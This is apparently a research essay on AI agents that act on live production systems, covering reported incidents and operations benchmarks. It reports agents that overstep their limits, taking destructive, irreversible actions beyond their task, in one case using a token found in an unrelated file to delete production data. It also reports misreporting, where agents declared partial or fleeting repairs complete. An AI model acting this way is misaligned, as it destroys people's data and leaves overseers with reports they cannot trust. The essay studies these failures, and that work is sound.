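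A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that there had been at least two such outages, both "small but entirely foreseeable". The employee said engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervening. The other outage reportedly involved Amazon Q Developer, another of the company's AI tools.

Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", not AI. The engineer's role had broader permissions than expected, and the company argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It called the interruption brief but gave no duration, and said that no customers had asked about it. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that the agent had deleted the environment.

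Amazon also called the claim of a second event at AWS "entirely false", though it had told the *Financial Times* that the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service". Both statements could be true if the second outage affected an internal system.

The deletion required both the agent's plan and a role broad enough to carry it out, and the argument over blame is partly about which of the two to name. The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* (2026) reports that Kiro normally needs sign-off from two people to push changes, but that here it had its operator's permissions. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access. That doesn't settle the argument, because a second reviewer could stop a bad plan from a person as well as from an agent.

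Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have deleted the same environment, but The Verge's reporter guesses that an engineer would scrap and rebuild a system only in dire circumstances. Amazon says it sees no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools, but it hasn't published figures that would let anyone check.

Deleting and recreating a test environment is a sensible repair, because it gives engineers a clean start and nobody depends on the system in the meantime. On a live service, it causes an outage that lasts until the rebuild is finished. The Kiro case would pass the counterfactual test only if Cost Explorer normally had a standby that could serve customers during the rebuild and the standby was missing that day. Nothing published suggests this. Amazon has not disclosed what the engineers asked for, or whether the agent had any information about who was using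 the environment. On the known facts, the outage resulted from a permissions failure combined with a plan suited to a test environment.

### Wrong targets in 2026

The clearest case of context-dependent harm happened at DataTalks.Club, an online community for people who work with data. In February 2026, a coding agent was helping to migrate its infrastructure with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud resources. Terraform records the resources it manages in a state file, and its "destroy" command deletes everything on that record. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) reports that the agent ran this command against an outdated state file, deleting the production database and its automatic backups. AWS support still had another copy and restored the data a day later.

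This incident passes the counterfactual test because the command did not specify a target. If the state file had listed only temporary resources, the same command would have been a routine clean-up. Terraform can also show what it is about to delete, so the missing fact was available beforehand, as in the AWS and OpenAI outages. Alexey Grigorev blamed himself in the title of his account, *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS*, which *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) cites.

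Two months later, an agent deleted the live data of PocketOS, which makes software for running car rental businesses. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Crane, describes the incident. On 24 April, the company was using Cursor, a coding tool, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 for a routine task in staging, a test copy of the system. When the agent's login details didn't match, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume (a virtual disk) at the hosting company Railway.

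Nothing in the agent's task permitted this. The agent found a token, a kind of password for programs, in an unrelated file. Crane's company had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know that it could also delete volumes. With one request to Railway's API, the interface programs use to send it commands, the agent deleted the production database and its backups in nine seconds. In its written explanation, the agent said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether staging and production shared the volume.

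The next morning, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars and PocketOS's customers, the rental companies, had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. He first restored a three-month-old backup, and after 30 hours Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the rest. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, reports that Railway recovered the data two days later.

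Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He agrees on the main events but disputes some of the criticism of Railway's design. Crane wrote that every Railway token has full authority and can't be restricted. Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds, including tokens for a single project, but admits that Railway didn't make the right choice obvious. He also says that anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, whereas the API deleted volumes immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to the API.

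The PocketOS deletion fails the counterfactual test because the command named a specific volume that held live data on any ordinary day. The agent was wrong about what it was deleting, and the token allowed the deletion.

People make this mistake too. The support post *PostgresSQL Volume lost* describes a Railway customer who, eleven days earlier, deleted the wrong volume with the same API command while trying to fix a conflict between two volumes. A Railway employee replied in *Postgress volume lost* that such a deletion was immediate and permanent. The API was evidently dangerous for people as well as agents. One difference is that the customer meant to delete a volume, while nobody at PocketOS had asked for a deletion.

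Railway also offers its own agent, and Abdelwahab writes that it holds every destructive operation for the user to review. A customer's complaint seems to conflict with this. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, johanstivenrengifo says they asked the agent to analyse a connection error, and it deleted the database, set up a new one and left an empty disk in place of one with about 400 MB of production backups. Kiro reportedly also chose to delete and recreate. The customer may have approved the change without realising what it would do, or the review step may have failed.

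Such cases have continued with later models. Antipov (2026) reports in *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame") that in July 2026 Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for the test one, and backups restored only part of the data. The developer had given the agent unrestricted rights. If the agent's command took the database's address from the project's settings, as many database tools do, it would have been harmless had the settings pointed to the test copy. The case would then pass the test, like the one at DataTalks.Club. Kaya and colleagues saw this in experiments with small models, where 23 commands meant for a staging database emptied the production one because every connection started in production.

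In October 2026 an agent reportedly wiped the finished season of a Swedish television show, *The Challenge*, weeks before its release. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* reports that the agent had access to the "production server". In television, that can mean the server where editors make the programme, so this may not have been a production system in the sense used here. TechRadar's *AI agent reportedly wipes entire season of Swedish TV show before premiere* reports the loss of hundreds of days of work and a postponed premiere. Deleting the only usable copy of a finished season would do harm on any day, so context explains little here.

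### Amazon's retail outages, March 2026

*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon's shopping site had four high-severity incidents in one week in early March 2026. The worst lasted six hours and kept shoppers from checking out, seeing prices or opening their accounts. Press reports described heavy order losses, but neither Roytburg nor Amazon's public statement gives a number.

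The dispute is about how much AI contributed. A document prepared for an internal Amazon meeting listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents since the third quarter of 2025. Someone deleted that reference before the meeting, according to the *Financial Times*, which saw both versions. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, also wrote that safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established and that Amazon would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the site.

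Amazon answered that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also denied adding approval requirements for engineers who work with AI, and told Fortune (2026) that the meeting was a regular weekly one.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Amazon's statement covers one week of outages, while the deleted reference described a pattern over several months. A change can also count as "AI-assisted" if an engineer used an AI's advice but none of its code. And Amazon could add friction to all changes in critical systems without singling out engineers who use AI. The reference may have been deleted to correct an error or to hide an embarrassing finding, and outsiders can't tell which.

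Amazon's claim that the cause of the AI-related incident was "unrelated to AI" is too strong, though, because by its own account the engineer acted on bad advice from an AI tool. Its other explanation, that its systems let one team's mistake spread further than it should have (a blast radius problem), is more convincing.

This incident may pass the counterfactual test. A wiki page usually becomes outdated because the system has changed since someone wrote it. If the advice was correct for the earlier system, the same step would once have been harmless, and the engineer acted on old information much as AWS's slow Enactor did. Amazon hasn't said what the step was, so the tool may instead have drawn a conclusion that was never true. Amazon hasn't published enough to classify the other outages that week.

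Amazon then began a 90-day "code safety reset", according to Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*. It reportedly covers about 335 systems. Stricter code review should catch some faulty changes, but it wouldn't have helped with an outdated wiki page unless a reviewer knew the system's current state better than the page's author had.

### How often does this happen?

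Nobody can calculate a failure rate from these cases, because nobody has published how many actions agents take on production systems. The available counts also measure different things. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports a survey by Undo, which sells debugging software, and *The Rollback Is the Product* (paddo, 2026) cites a survey by the monitoring company New Relic. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues public reports, and Al Hasan and Biswas searched the problems that users of AI coding tools had posted on GitHub.

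| Source of the count | What it counts | Result | Does it isolate agents' actions in production? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undo survey, July and August 2026 | Engineering leaders whose organisation had an incident linked to AI coding tools in six months | 81% of 300 | No, it includes faulty AI-written code |
| New Relic survey, June 2026 | Engineering leaders who see more production incidents traceable to AI-generated code | 78% of 200 | No, it concerns code |
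| Agent Incident Registry, 2022 to September 2026 | Harm without an attacker, where a generative AI system acted | 34 records | Partly, but it includes harm outside production systems |
| GitHub issues | Confirmed safety failures of coding agents | 547, of which 170 involved data loss | No, it includes developers' own machines |

Two kinds of outage attributed to AI do not show how well an agent acts on a live system. When an engineer deploys AI-written code that crashes, the fault may have nothing to do with the system's state, and the agent may never have touched production. Some reports also attribute outages to AI because companies hurried to patch flaws that AI had found, as Forlini describes.

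The 81% is compatible with a low risk per change. If incidents happen independently and at the same average rate in every organisation, and 19% of organisations had none in six months, the average is −ln(0.19), or about 1.7 incidents per organisation. The firms in the UK regulator's review averaged about 17,500 changes each in six months. At that volume, 1.7 incidents would be one for every 10,500 changes involving AI tools if the tools had a part in every change, or one for every 1,050 if they had a part in a tenth. The survey doesn't show what share of changes involved AI tools, and Undo has an interest in the problem looking large.

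The registry, by contrast, is limited to what someone made public. Most of its 487 records describe attacks or demonstrations by researchers. Of the 92 failures without an attacker, 87 did real harm, and many of those involved other kinds of automation, such as self-driving vehicles. The table's 34 come from the 38 in which a generative system acted. Only one of the 38 involved an agent that needed approval for its actions. That may be because approvals work, because few such agents were running, or because their failures went unreported. Kumar and colleagues warn against treating their counts as rates, and disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.

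The total number of agent actions is missing from these incident counts, but a figure from Vercel, a company that hosts websites, gives some idea of its size. According to paddo, Vercel's chief executive put the total at about six million deployments a day in June 2026, with coding agents triggering more than half. If one in a million of those three million agent deployments did serious harm, there would be three cases a day, enough to match the registry's 34 in less than two weeks. So either the risk per deployment is much lower than that, or most of the harm never reaches a public catalogue. The figure is also a poor guide to riskier actions, because many of these deployments are previews, temporary copies that customers never see.

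AI agents in operations may mostly read data. The Amazon team that runs Kiro's servers uses an agent to investigate alarms, and Somarouthu (2026) reports in *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* that 96.9% of the agent's tool calls only read data. The agent has read-only access to the team's AWS accounts, and an engineer decides what to do. In one case, the agent posted a diagnosis with supporting evidence less than 14 minutes after an alarm fired at 2:33 a.m.

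Any future estimate of risk will depend on whether it counts all tool calls or only those that change something. If 3.1% of calls change something, and one such call in 10,000 does harm, the risk per tool call is about one in 323,000. A company could truthfully publish the per-call figure and make its agent look 32 times safer. The 3.1% also doesn't measure how often this agent changes production, because it includes harmless steps such as writing on a ticket. And one team's figure can't represent agents like those at PocketOS or Replit, which could delete data.

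Read-only use also carries risk, because a person may act on a wrong diagnosis. In Undo's survey, 93% of leaders said a false statement by an AI model had led to a wrong diagnosis of a problem's cause. Kumar and colleagues list 36 cases in which a person acted on an AI system's output, and 31 of them did real harm. The Amazon engineer who acted on outdated wiki advice would fit that group.

None of the documented cases resembles the ten-server restart, in which a correct command overloads a busy system. This may be because companies have seldom let agents restart servers or shift traffic alone, or because such harm is harder to trace to an agent. A deleted database leaves an obvious gap and a record of the command, whereas an overload after an agent's restart could look like an ordinary traffic problem or an outage caused by conventional automation.

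That may change as agents take over more emergency work. *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (Hochstein, 2026) responds to a proposal by the engineer Boris Tane to make agents the first responders to alarms and call in people only when the agent can't solve the problem. Hochstein compares this to automating a control system with some of the most complex software ever built, and expects it to cause strange incidents. Tane thinks most teams won't adopt his proposal, though he has founded a company to sell it.

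## How well do AI agents judge the state of a system before they act?

In recent tests, AI agents inspected a system many times before changing it and often found the fault. They were less reliable at choosing a safe repair and recognising whether it had worked. None of the benchmarks described here reports results for the same task at different loads, so their scores don't show whether an agent would avoid a routine step when the load makes it dangerous.

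Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) reviewed research up to August 2026 in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* and found the same imbalance. The evidence is fairly strong for agents that read data and diagnose faults, but much weaker for agents that change systems.

### How a test works

To test an agent, researchers run a copy of a cloud service, usually on Kubernetes, and send it artificial traffic. They then break something, for example by giving one program the wrong port number. The agent gets tools for reading logs and changing the system, and a fixed time to find and repair the fault. A program then checks whether the service has recovered.

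*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) provides 90 such problems and can add noise, meaning brief disturbances unrelated to the fault. The best agent, Claude Code with Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, correctly diagnosed and repaired 61% of problems without noise and 54% with it. Agents tended to pursue the first plausible anomaly they saw, which was sometimes the noise.

The agents did well on 34 problems from two older benchmarks, AIOpsLab and ITBench, where the best repair rate was 83%. They did much worse on 13 problems with new kinds of failure. Claude Code fully solved 28% of these when tested without noise and 49% when tested with it. Noise is unlikely to have helped, so the difference between those two scores mostly reflects how unstable a score based on 13 problems is.

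Some of the new problems are metastable failures. In one, clients wait only 50 milliseconds for an answer and retry up to 30 times, so a brief shortage of processor time starts a retry storm. With 31 attempts per request, the safe load under the rule from Huang and colleagues is about 3% of capacity. The clients' behaviour and a shortage of resources together cause the failures in these problems, and no agent identified both.

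### What the scores leave out

Two newer benchmarks are stricter. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) injects about 60 overlapping faults in an hour and wakes the agent every two minutes. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tested ten recent models on 20 tasks, for a total of 3,000 trials. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best, passing 59% of its trials on average, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 54%.

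The table's entries for AIOpsLab, ITBench and DBA-Bench (a database benchmark) rely mainly on a comparison by Fu and colleagues, which counts "not stated" as "no".

| Benchmark | Size | Best result | Do side effects cost points? | Is doing nothing ever right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIOpsLab (2025) | 48 tasks | 83% repaired, on problems reused in SREGym | No | In two problems, which test only detection |
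| ITBench (2025) | 42 operations tasks | The same 83%, which covers both benchmarks | No | No |
| SREGym (2026) | 90 tasks | 61% diagnosed and repaired | No | No |
| DBA-Bench (2026) | 106 tasks | 18% repaired safely | Yes | No |
| SRE-Marathon (2026) | About 60 faults a run | 41.3 points out of 100 | Only attempts at forbidden operations | No |
| Incident-Arena (2026) | 20 tasks | 60% to 65% for the best setting (the paper gives several figures) | Yes | No |

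In Incident-Arena, an agent passes only if the service recovers and the repair is safe, meaning that it survives a restart, preserves data and stays within the permitted changes. According to the paper's table of verdicts, service recovered in 2,129 trials, but 990 of those repairs failed the safety check (other counts in the paper differ slightly). If recovery alone had counted, the pass rate would have been 71% instead of 38%. In 448 trials, the agent changed a setting that the task did not allow, often in a part of the system unrelated to the fault.

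These benchmarks hardly test whether an agent can leave a healthy system alone. Fu and colleagues point to an exception, ORCA-bench, where 195 of 1,079 cases contain no fault. But it uses recorded data, so the agent can only report a false alarm, not act on it.

Tian and colleagues instead compare the harm to users when an agent is running with the harm in a run where no agent acted. Users fared worse with the agent in seven of 19 configurations, by as much as 50%. Some of this difference is chance. One agent never changed anything, yet users appeared to fare 1% to 7% better with it. Another made only five changes in three runs, and users fared 24% worse, so either one of those changes was very damaging or the measure is noisy. The researchers also used inexpensive models, not the most capable ones. Still, a simple script that always responds to a given alert with the same action scored 33.5,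 higher than all but one of the AI configurations.

None of these tests includes a colleague working on the same system. SRE-Marathon comes closest, because many of its faults arrive as new code or settings while the agent is working, and about six faults are active at a time. Incident-Arena's traffic rises and falls in a cycle, but each task has only one traffic pattern.

Timing matters in a few Incident-Arena tasks, where database maintenance disrupts the service and the agent has to reschedule the maintenance. In 145 trials, the agent took every step of the reference repair but chose a time that was still unsafe.

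### A repair that passes at half load

An agent can earn full marks for a harmful action, as in this hypothetical task based on the ten-server restart. A wrong setting makes the servers slowly run out of database connections, and errors rise. The agent finds and corrects the setting, then restarts the servers three at a time to apply the change.

| | During the test | At peak in production |
|---|---|---|
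| Requests a second | 500 | 850 |
| Load on each server before the restart | 50% | 85% |
| Load on each server with seven running | 71% | 121% |
| Result | Errors stop and the agent passes | The remaining servers are overloaded |

The diagnosis and the commands are the same in both columns. If the test runs only at half load, an agent that never considered the headroom can score as well as one that checked it.

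Testing at peak load might not be enough either, because Incident-Arena measures recovery for three minutes after the agent has finished. If the restart overloaded the service for two minutes and the service then recovered, the agent would still pass. It would fail only if something, such as retries, kept the overload going. SRE-Marathon records harm to users throughout the run but doesn't count it in the main score.

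A weaker test would also pass an agent that restarted the servers without correcting the setting. Clark and colleagues report that a program that just keeps restarting things can "solve" 8 of 18 ITBench repair problems, because restarting clears the alert but leaves the fault in place. In production, the errors would return. If they returned every five hours and the daily peak lasted six hours, at least one restart a day would fall within the peak.

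In SREGym, commands to restart services accounted for 29% to 40% of the changes made by Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

### What agents check, and when they stop

In SREGym, agents ran about 19 to 28 read-only commands before their first repair step. But most of these commands listed the parts of the system or retrieved their logs, which usually doesn't reveal how much spare capacity is left. Claude Code and Codex used performance measurements and request traces in only 2% to 3% of their tool calls, compared with 15% to 17% for Stratus, an agent designed for operations. An agent could therefore make twenty checks before restarting a server without learning whether the other servers could carry the load.

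A correct diagnosis doesn't guarantee a suitable repair. Qi, Luan and colleagues tested this on 302 incidents, each with a list of valid repairs, in *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?* (2026). The strongest language models, which could look up related material, named the faulty service in 91% to nearly 100% of cases but chose a valid repair in only 37% to 60%. A typical mistake is to restart a service when the fault is in the rule that routes traffic to it. Even when methods identified both the service and the type of fault, they chose an invalid repair 40% to 62% of the time.

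In SREGym, agents also repaired 22% to 62% of the problems they had misdiagnosed, sometimes by trying a fix that usually suits the symptom. Such fixes are useful in a test, but they are the kind most likely to fail when the system is in an unusual state.

Agents also have trouble judging the state after a repair. In Incident-Arena, they took their first correct step after a median of 3.3 minutes. They completed every step of the reference repair in 1,638 trials, but only 59% of those trials passed. Some agents declared success while a backlog was still clearing, and others spoiled a good repair by making more changes. Models passed 44% of trials when given the most time to reason and 39% when given the least, a difference small enough to be chance.

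In a separate experiment, Fu and colleagues had an outside process restore the fault about once a second, so no repair could last. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported success after a test happened to pass in the brief gap before the fault returned. Without the interference, it repaired the fault and reported this correctly in all 17 runs. Like the slow Enactor at AWS, the agent went wrong by relying on one successful check, which is weak evidence about a system that keeps changing.

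An agent can also be wrong about whether a system is real. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic found that in four security tests its models had discounted evidence that they were connected to live outside systems.

### Changing the state while the action stays the same

The counterfactual test can be run as an experiment that keeps the action the same and changes the system. Kaya and colleagues did this without a language model, running 22 scripted mistakes, such as dropping a table, on four database systems under different permissions and backup arrangements. Each vendor's minimum recommended backup was enough to undo every loss of protected records. So the lasting harm from the same command depended heavily on how engineers had set up the system. The experiment did not vary load or timing.

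*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) varied the request while keeping the system and the correct action the same. It used 32 versions of each of 69 tasks, such as deleting old branches of code or restarting a service, and tested five combinations of agent and model, all with small or older models.

Vague targets reduced the agents' accuracy the most. Of the runs in which the agent acted, 68% were fully correct when the request named its target exactly, but only 9% were when several objects fitted the description. Agents usually guessed which one was meant, although some models asked a question fairly often. Agents also exceeded the permitted scope more often on tasks that change running systems, doing so in 60% of runs on deployment and traffic tasks and 77% on infrastructure tasks, compared with at most 38% on other kinds of task.

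Warnings about blast radius made almost no difference to whether agents acted. Agents acted in 65.5% of runs when the request described a contained system and in 64.0% when it described a shared or production one. The system was the same in both cases, so an agent that ignored the wording and inspected the system would have had no reason to behave differently. The result shows that agents pay little attention to warnings in a request, but it doesn't show how they respond to real danger in the system. Ji and colleagues left timing and the environment, among other things, for later work.

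The missing experiment would give an agent the same alert, the same fault and the same request in two states. In one, the standard repair is safe. In the other, it would cause an overload because traffic is at its peak or a colleague has taken servers out for maintenance. Let *P*(safe) and *P*(unsafe) be the shares of trials in which the agent carries out the standard repair. A simple measure of judgement is

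*J = P*(safe) *− P*(unsafe).

An agent that always acts or never acts has a *J* of 0. A perfect agent scores 1 because it acts in every safe trial and, in unsafe ones, waits, adds capacity first or restarts one server at a time. An agent that acts in 95% of safe trials and 90% of unsafe ones has a *J* of only 0.05 (0.95 − 0.90), although it would look excellent if tested only in the safe state.

The experiment also needs tasks in which high load does not matter, such as correcting a setting that takes effect without a restart. Otherwise an agent could score well by refusing to act whenever load is high. In some trials, the system's state should change after the agent has read it, to test whether the agent checks again.

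Running twenty tasks 50 times in each of two states would take 2,000 trials. An average GPT-6 Astra trial cost $3.28 in Incident-Arena, so the model fees would come to only about $6,600. If the trials were independent, 2,000 would be enough to detect a difference of about five percentage points.

### Should agents be the first responders?

Boris Tane makes the optimistic case in *On-Call Is Now Theatre* (2026), which argues that companies set their alarms and rotas around the scarcity of human attention. An engineer woken at night can look at only a few measurements, so companies set alarms to ignore small warning signs. An agent could run thousands of checks and investigate several explanations at once. Tane also wants agents to check each change against current traffic before release, for instance to see whether it would lock a database table that customers are using. An agent that did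 this reliably would prevent some of the harm from changes that are safe only under certain conditions.

Some practical evidence suggests that AI agents can diagnose problems in a system. In Anthropic's *Claude on call*, an engineer describes asking Claude why about 44 tests weren't running. Claude found that they had disappeared when someone switched on a feature that morning. But this is one example from the company that sells the model, and it concerns software tests, where a mistake is less likely to affect customers.

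Lorin Hochstein accepts that agents will handle many incidents well, and that a control system needs to be complex to cope with many different states. But he worries that agents pursue goals in ways a human colleague would not, and he expects more capable models to be harder to predict. In the incident he fears, the agents try to repair the system, make it worse and keep trying instead of calling for help. The engineers who step in then have to understand both the original fault and what the agents have done.

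Tane's plan works only if an agent knows when it has failed, and the benchmarks support Hochstein on this point. In Incident-Arena's tasks with several faults, agents made only part of the required repair in 595 trials and declared the job complete in 549 of them (92%). Their only alternative was to run out of time, so some might have called a person if they could. Kaya and colleagues found a related problem with small models, which left no usable account in at least 20% of the trials where they did damage, mostly because they ran out of turns.

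Tane compares agents with a tired engineer, but few of these studies include people. One that does is DBA-Bench. Fu and colleagues cite its finding that human database administrators safely repaired 93% of the problems, against 18% for the best automated method. The newest models might do better than that method, and an engineer woken at 3 a.m. might do worse than those administrators.

Tane suggests that teams begin with one noisy alarm, give an agent read-only access, and compare its conclusions with the engineers' for two weeks. This tests diagnosis safely and with little effort, but it wouldn't show what the agent would do with permission to restart servers at peak load.

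## What would an agent need to know before it acts?

Before an agent restarts a server at peak load, it needs to know more than which part of the system is faulty. The outages described so far suggest eight kinds of information it would need. In most of those outages, someone could have looked up the missing fact at the time.

A Microsoft 365 outage on 22 January 2026 is a simple example. It began shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time on a Thursday, according to *Microsoft Restores 365 Services After Hours of Disruption* (Hill, 2026). Microsoft blamed high load and a temporary shortage of capacity during maintenance, along with another company's network problem. According to Microsoft's notice, reproduced by Excel Micro (2026), the maintenance had reduced capacity in part of the North American infrastructure. Neither account mentions a hidden defect like the one in November. If there was none,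 an operator could have foreseen the shortage by comparing the afternoon's load with the machines still running.

### Eight facts and where to find them

| Information | Where an agent could read it | How quickly it goes out of date | Outage it might have exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present load, and a forecast for as long as the action lasts | Live traffic measurements, and traffic at the same hour on earlier days | Seconds to minutes | Twitter's load test on a busy day |
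| Headroom after the action, in the system itself and in whatever it depends on | A calculation from the load, the machines left running and the tested capacity of each | As quickly as the load (and any software release can change the tested capacity) | Slack, February 2022 |
| Healthy spare copies that could take over now | The load balancer, plus a test request to each copy | Seconds | Azure network gateways, September 2026 |
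| Maintenance, deployments and incidents in progress | Change calendar, deployment tool, incident channel | Minutes | Microsoft 365, January 2026 |
| Shared dependencies and hard limits | Service map, quota pages, operating system settings | Days for the map, but each added machine can use up more of a limit | Kinesis, 2020, and OpenAI, 2024 |
| Whether this is production, and whose data it holds | The account and address that the command will actually use, and recent customer activity | Immediately, if a settings file or connection changes | DataTalks.Club, February 2026 |
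| Whether the action can be undone, and how old the last tested backup is | Documentation for the exact command, and the date of the last successful restore | Hours, as new data arrives | PocketOS, April 2026 |
| Age and completeness of all these readings | Timestamps, version numbers, and a count of the machines that reported | Continuously | DynamoDB, 2025, and Google's quota rightsizer, 2021 |

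These sources are not equally reliable. Bilal and colleagues class written policies and approved settings as authoritative, though they warn both can drift from the live system. They treat tickets and operating instructions only as advice, because the steps become outdated. The Amazon engineer relied on this kind of source when following a tool's advice from an outdated wiki.

Giving an agent access to most of these sources is practical. Somarouthu reports that the Kiro team's agent can read the team's AWS accounts, logs, tickets, deployment pipelines, code reviews and Slack messages. In one investigation, it matched every error with a record of where the request had gone, and traced 96.5% of them to two of the service's isolated cells. It then checked whether the cells had uneven quotas and exposed a latent bug in another service. An engineer could have done the same, but probably not on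 a weekend night. However, this agent started from an alarm, while an agent deciding whether to restart a server would have to look for such limits before anything had gone wrong.

The order of the readings also matters. The same agent took almost 14 minutes to diagnose another alarm. If six relevant changes happen every hour, a reading taken at the start of such an investigation has about a 75% chance of being out of date by the end. An agent should therefore read the service map and backup records first, and the load and server health last.

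### One restart in a group of twenty

Suppose an agent is about to restart one server in a group of twenty. Its monitoring tool shows 78% load, but the readings are four minutes old. Two servers are already out for maintenance, and traffic is forecast to rise 12%. The operator does not allow any server to exceed 95% of its capacity.

The answer depends on how the monitoring tool calculates the 78%. It might divide the traffic by the capacity of all 20 servers, or average the load on the 18 that are running.

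| | 78% of all twenty servers' capacity | 78% average on the 18 running servers |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic, in servers' worth of capacity | 15.6 | 14.04 |
| Load on each of the 18 servers now | 86.7% | 78% |
| Load on each of the other 17 during the restart, if traffic stays the same | 91.8% | 82.6% |
| Load on each of the other 17 after the 12% rise | 102.8% | 92.5% |

If the figure covers all twenty servers, the restart could overload the other 17. If it covers only the running ones, the restart stays within the rule. Taking a fresh reading wouldn't help, because the agent has the figure but doesn't know which servers it covers.

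If the figure does cover all twenty, the agent also needs to know when the extra traffic will arrive. If it builds up evenly over an hour from the time of the reading and the restart takes five minutes, the load reaches only 93.4% before the server returns, so the restart is still acceptable. But if the traffic builds up over ten minutes, 40% of the rise has already happened since the agent took its readings. Restarting now would immediately put the other 17 servers at 96.2%, rather than the 91.8% calculated from the old readings, and at 101.7% five minutes later.

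Refusing to restart wouldn't fully solve the problem either, because the full rise would push the servers to 97.1% even with all 18 running. The agent would do better to find out when the maintenance ends. Once both servers are back, it could restart the faulty one and leave the other 19 at 92%.

The agent should also check whether the faulty server is still answering requests. If it has stopped, the other 17 are already handling its share of the requests, and restarting it won't reduce capacity any further.

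Some details don't affect the decision. A forecast of 10% instead of 12% would give 100.9% and 90.8%, which wouldn't change the decision under either definition. An agent can limit how much it reads by asking whether the plausible values of a fact would lead to different decisions.

### Old readings that are still good enough

An agent that refused to act after any change to the system would rarely act. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 16 kinds of operation, including restarting jobs, deleting files and changing access rights. Another program changed the system after the agent had read its state but before the agent acted. Some changes made the action unsafe, such as a failed validation of the data the agent was about to promote, while others, such as a new audit note, were harmless.

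The researchers compared several checks on a real database. A check that blocked the action if anything had changed anywhere also blocked every harmless case. A check on the record's version number blocked 80% of them. A check that retested the safety conditions, such as whether the data still passed validation, blocked none. All three stopped every unsafe action that the stated conditions covered. But when the researchers added five hazards that the conditions didn't cover, the check that retested conditions missed all five.

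For the group of twenty, the condition is that the other 17 servers would stay below 95%. The agent should recalculate this with fresh numbers just before the restart. Checking a version number wouldn't reveal a rise in traffic, because traffic can rise without anyone editing a record. *Approved Too Late* (2026) makes the related point that approvals can expire because automatic controls keep changing the system.

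An agent needs a fresh reading of the system's state before it acts, however confident it is. The small models Zheng and colleagues used put 87% of their proposals in the highest of ten confidence bands, and their confidence was almost useless for telling safe proposals from unsafe ones. This isn't surprising, since the models had no information about the change that determined whether a proposal was safe.

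### Why the picture stays incomplete

Shared dependencies are probably the hardest item on the list to identify. *Evaluating Asynchronous Semantics in Trace-Discovered Resilience Models* (2025) notes that documentation can miss retries, fallbacks and background jobs.

Software can build a dependency map from traces, which record each request's path through the services. But *TORAI* (2026) points out that many diagnostic methods assume every service records traces, although blind spots are still common in production. Some systems have as many as 1,500 services. If 95% of services record traces and the gaps are random, a request that passes through ten services has about a 60% chance of being fully visible. The map also changes. *A Microservice Graph Generator with Production Characteristics* (2024) found that dependency maps in data from Alibaba, a Chinese technology company, had more than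 45 call patterns each on average, and that the mix of patterns shifted over time.

*Zero-Instrumentation Dependency Discovery for Guided Microservice Migration Using eBPF* (2026) observes network connections from inside the operating system instead of relying on traces. In three minutes, its tool found all 20 services in a test system and 32 links between them. But the researchers had built the test system themselves and sent it steady traffic. They acknowledge having no evidence about paths that programs use rarely or only under certain conditions.

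Those paths matter a great deal. Slack's app queried every section of a database only if an entry was missing from the cache, and Teams traffic moved to the Exchange Online gateways only after a failover. If programs use a path once a day on average, at random moments, a tool that watches for three minutes has a 0.2% chance of catching it. For a 95% chance, the tool would have to watch for three days. If programs use the path only during outages, the tool might miss it even after months.

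Monitoring can also fail along with the service. AWS reports that during its December 2021 outage, network congestion reduced the real-time monitoring data available to its operators, so they had to rely on logs to find the source. In January 2026, Microsoft's status page seemed to fail along with the service, according to The Stack's *Microsoft 365 outage redmond does the load balancing shuffle again* (2026).

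Partial data can be more misleading than none. Imagine that 14 of 18 servers are at 80% load and the other four are at 100% and too busy to report. A tool that averages the reports it receives will show 80%, although the true average is 84% and four servers are overloaded. An agent that compares the number of reports with the number of servers will at least notice that four are missing.

The November outage is a harder case because better information might not have prevented it. An agent could have read the traffic peak, the maintenance and the shift of Teams traffic correctly and still gone ahead, because Microsoft considered the combination safe and nobody knew about the July defect. Experience with other systems wouldn't have helped either, since Microsoft reports that the defect was specific to a configuration Exchange Online uses and was absent from standard Windows.

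Bilal and colleagues state that even a flawless check guarantees only the properties in its model of the system, and does not protect against states that the model leaves out.

### Ashby's law of requisite variety

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist who helped found the study of control in machines and living things, made a general argument in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) about how much a controller must be able to represent.

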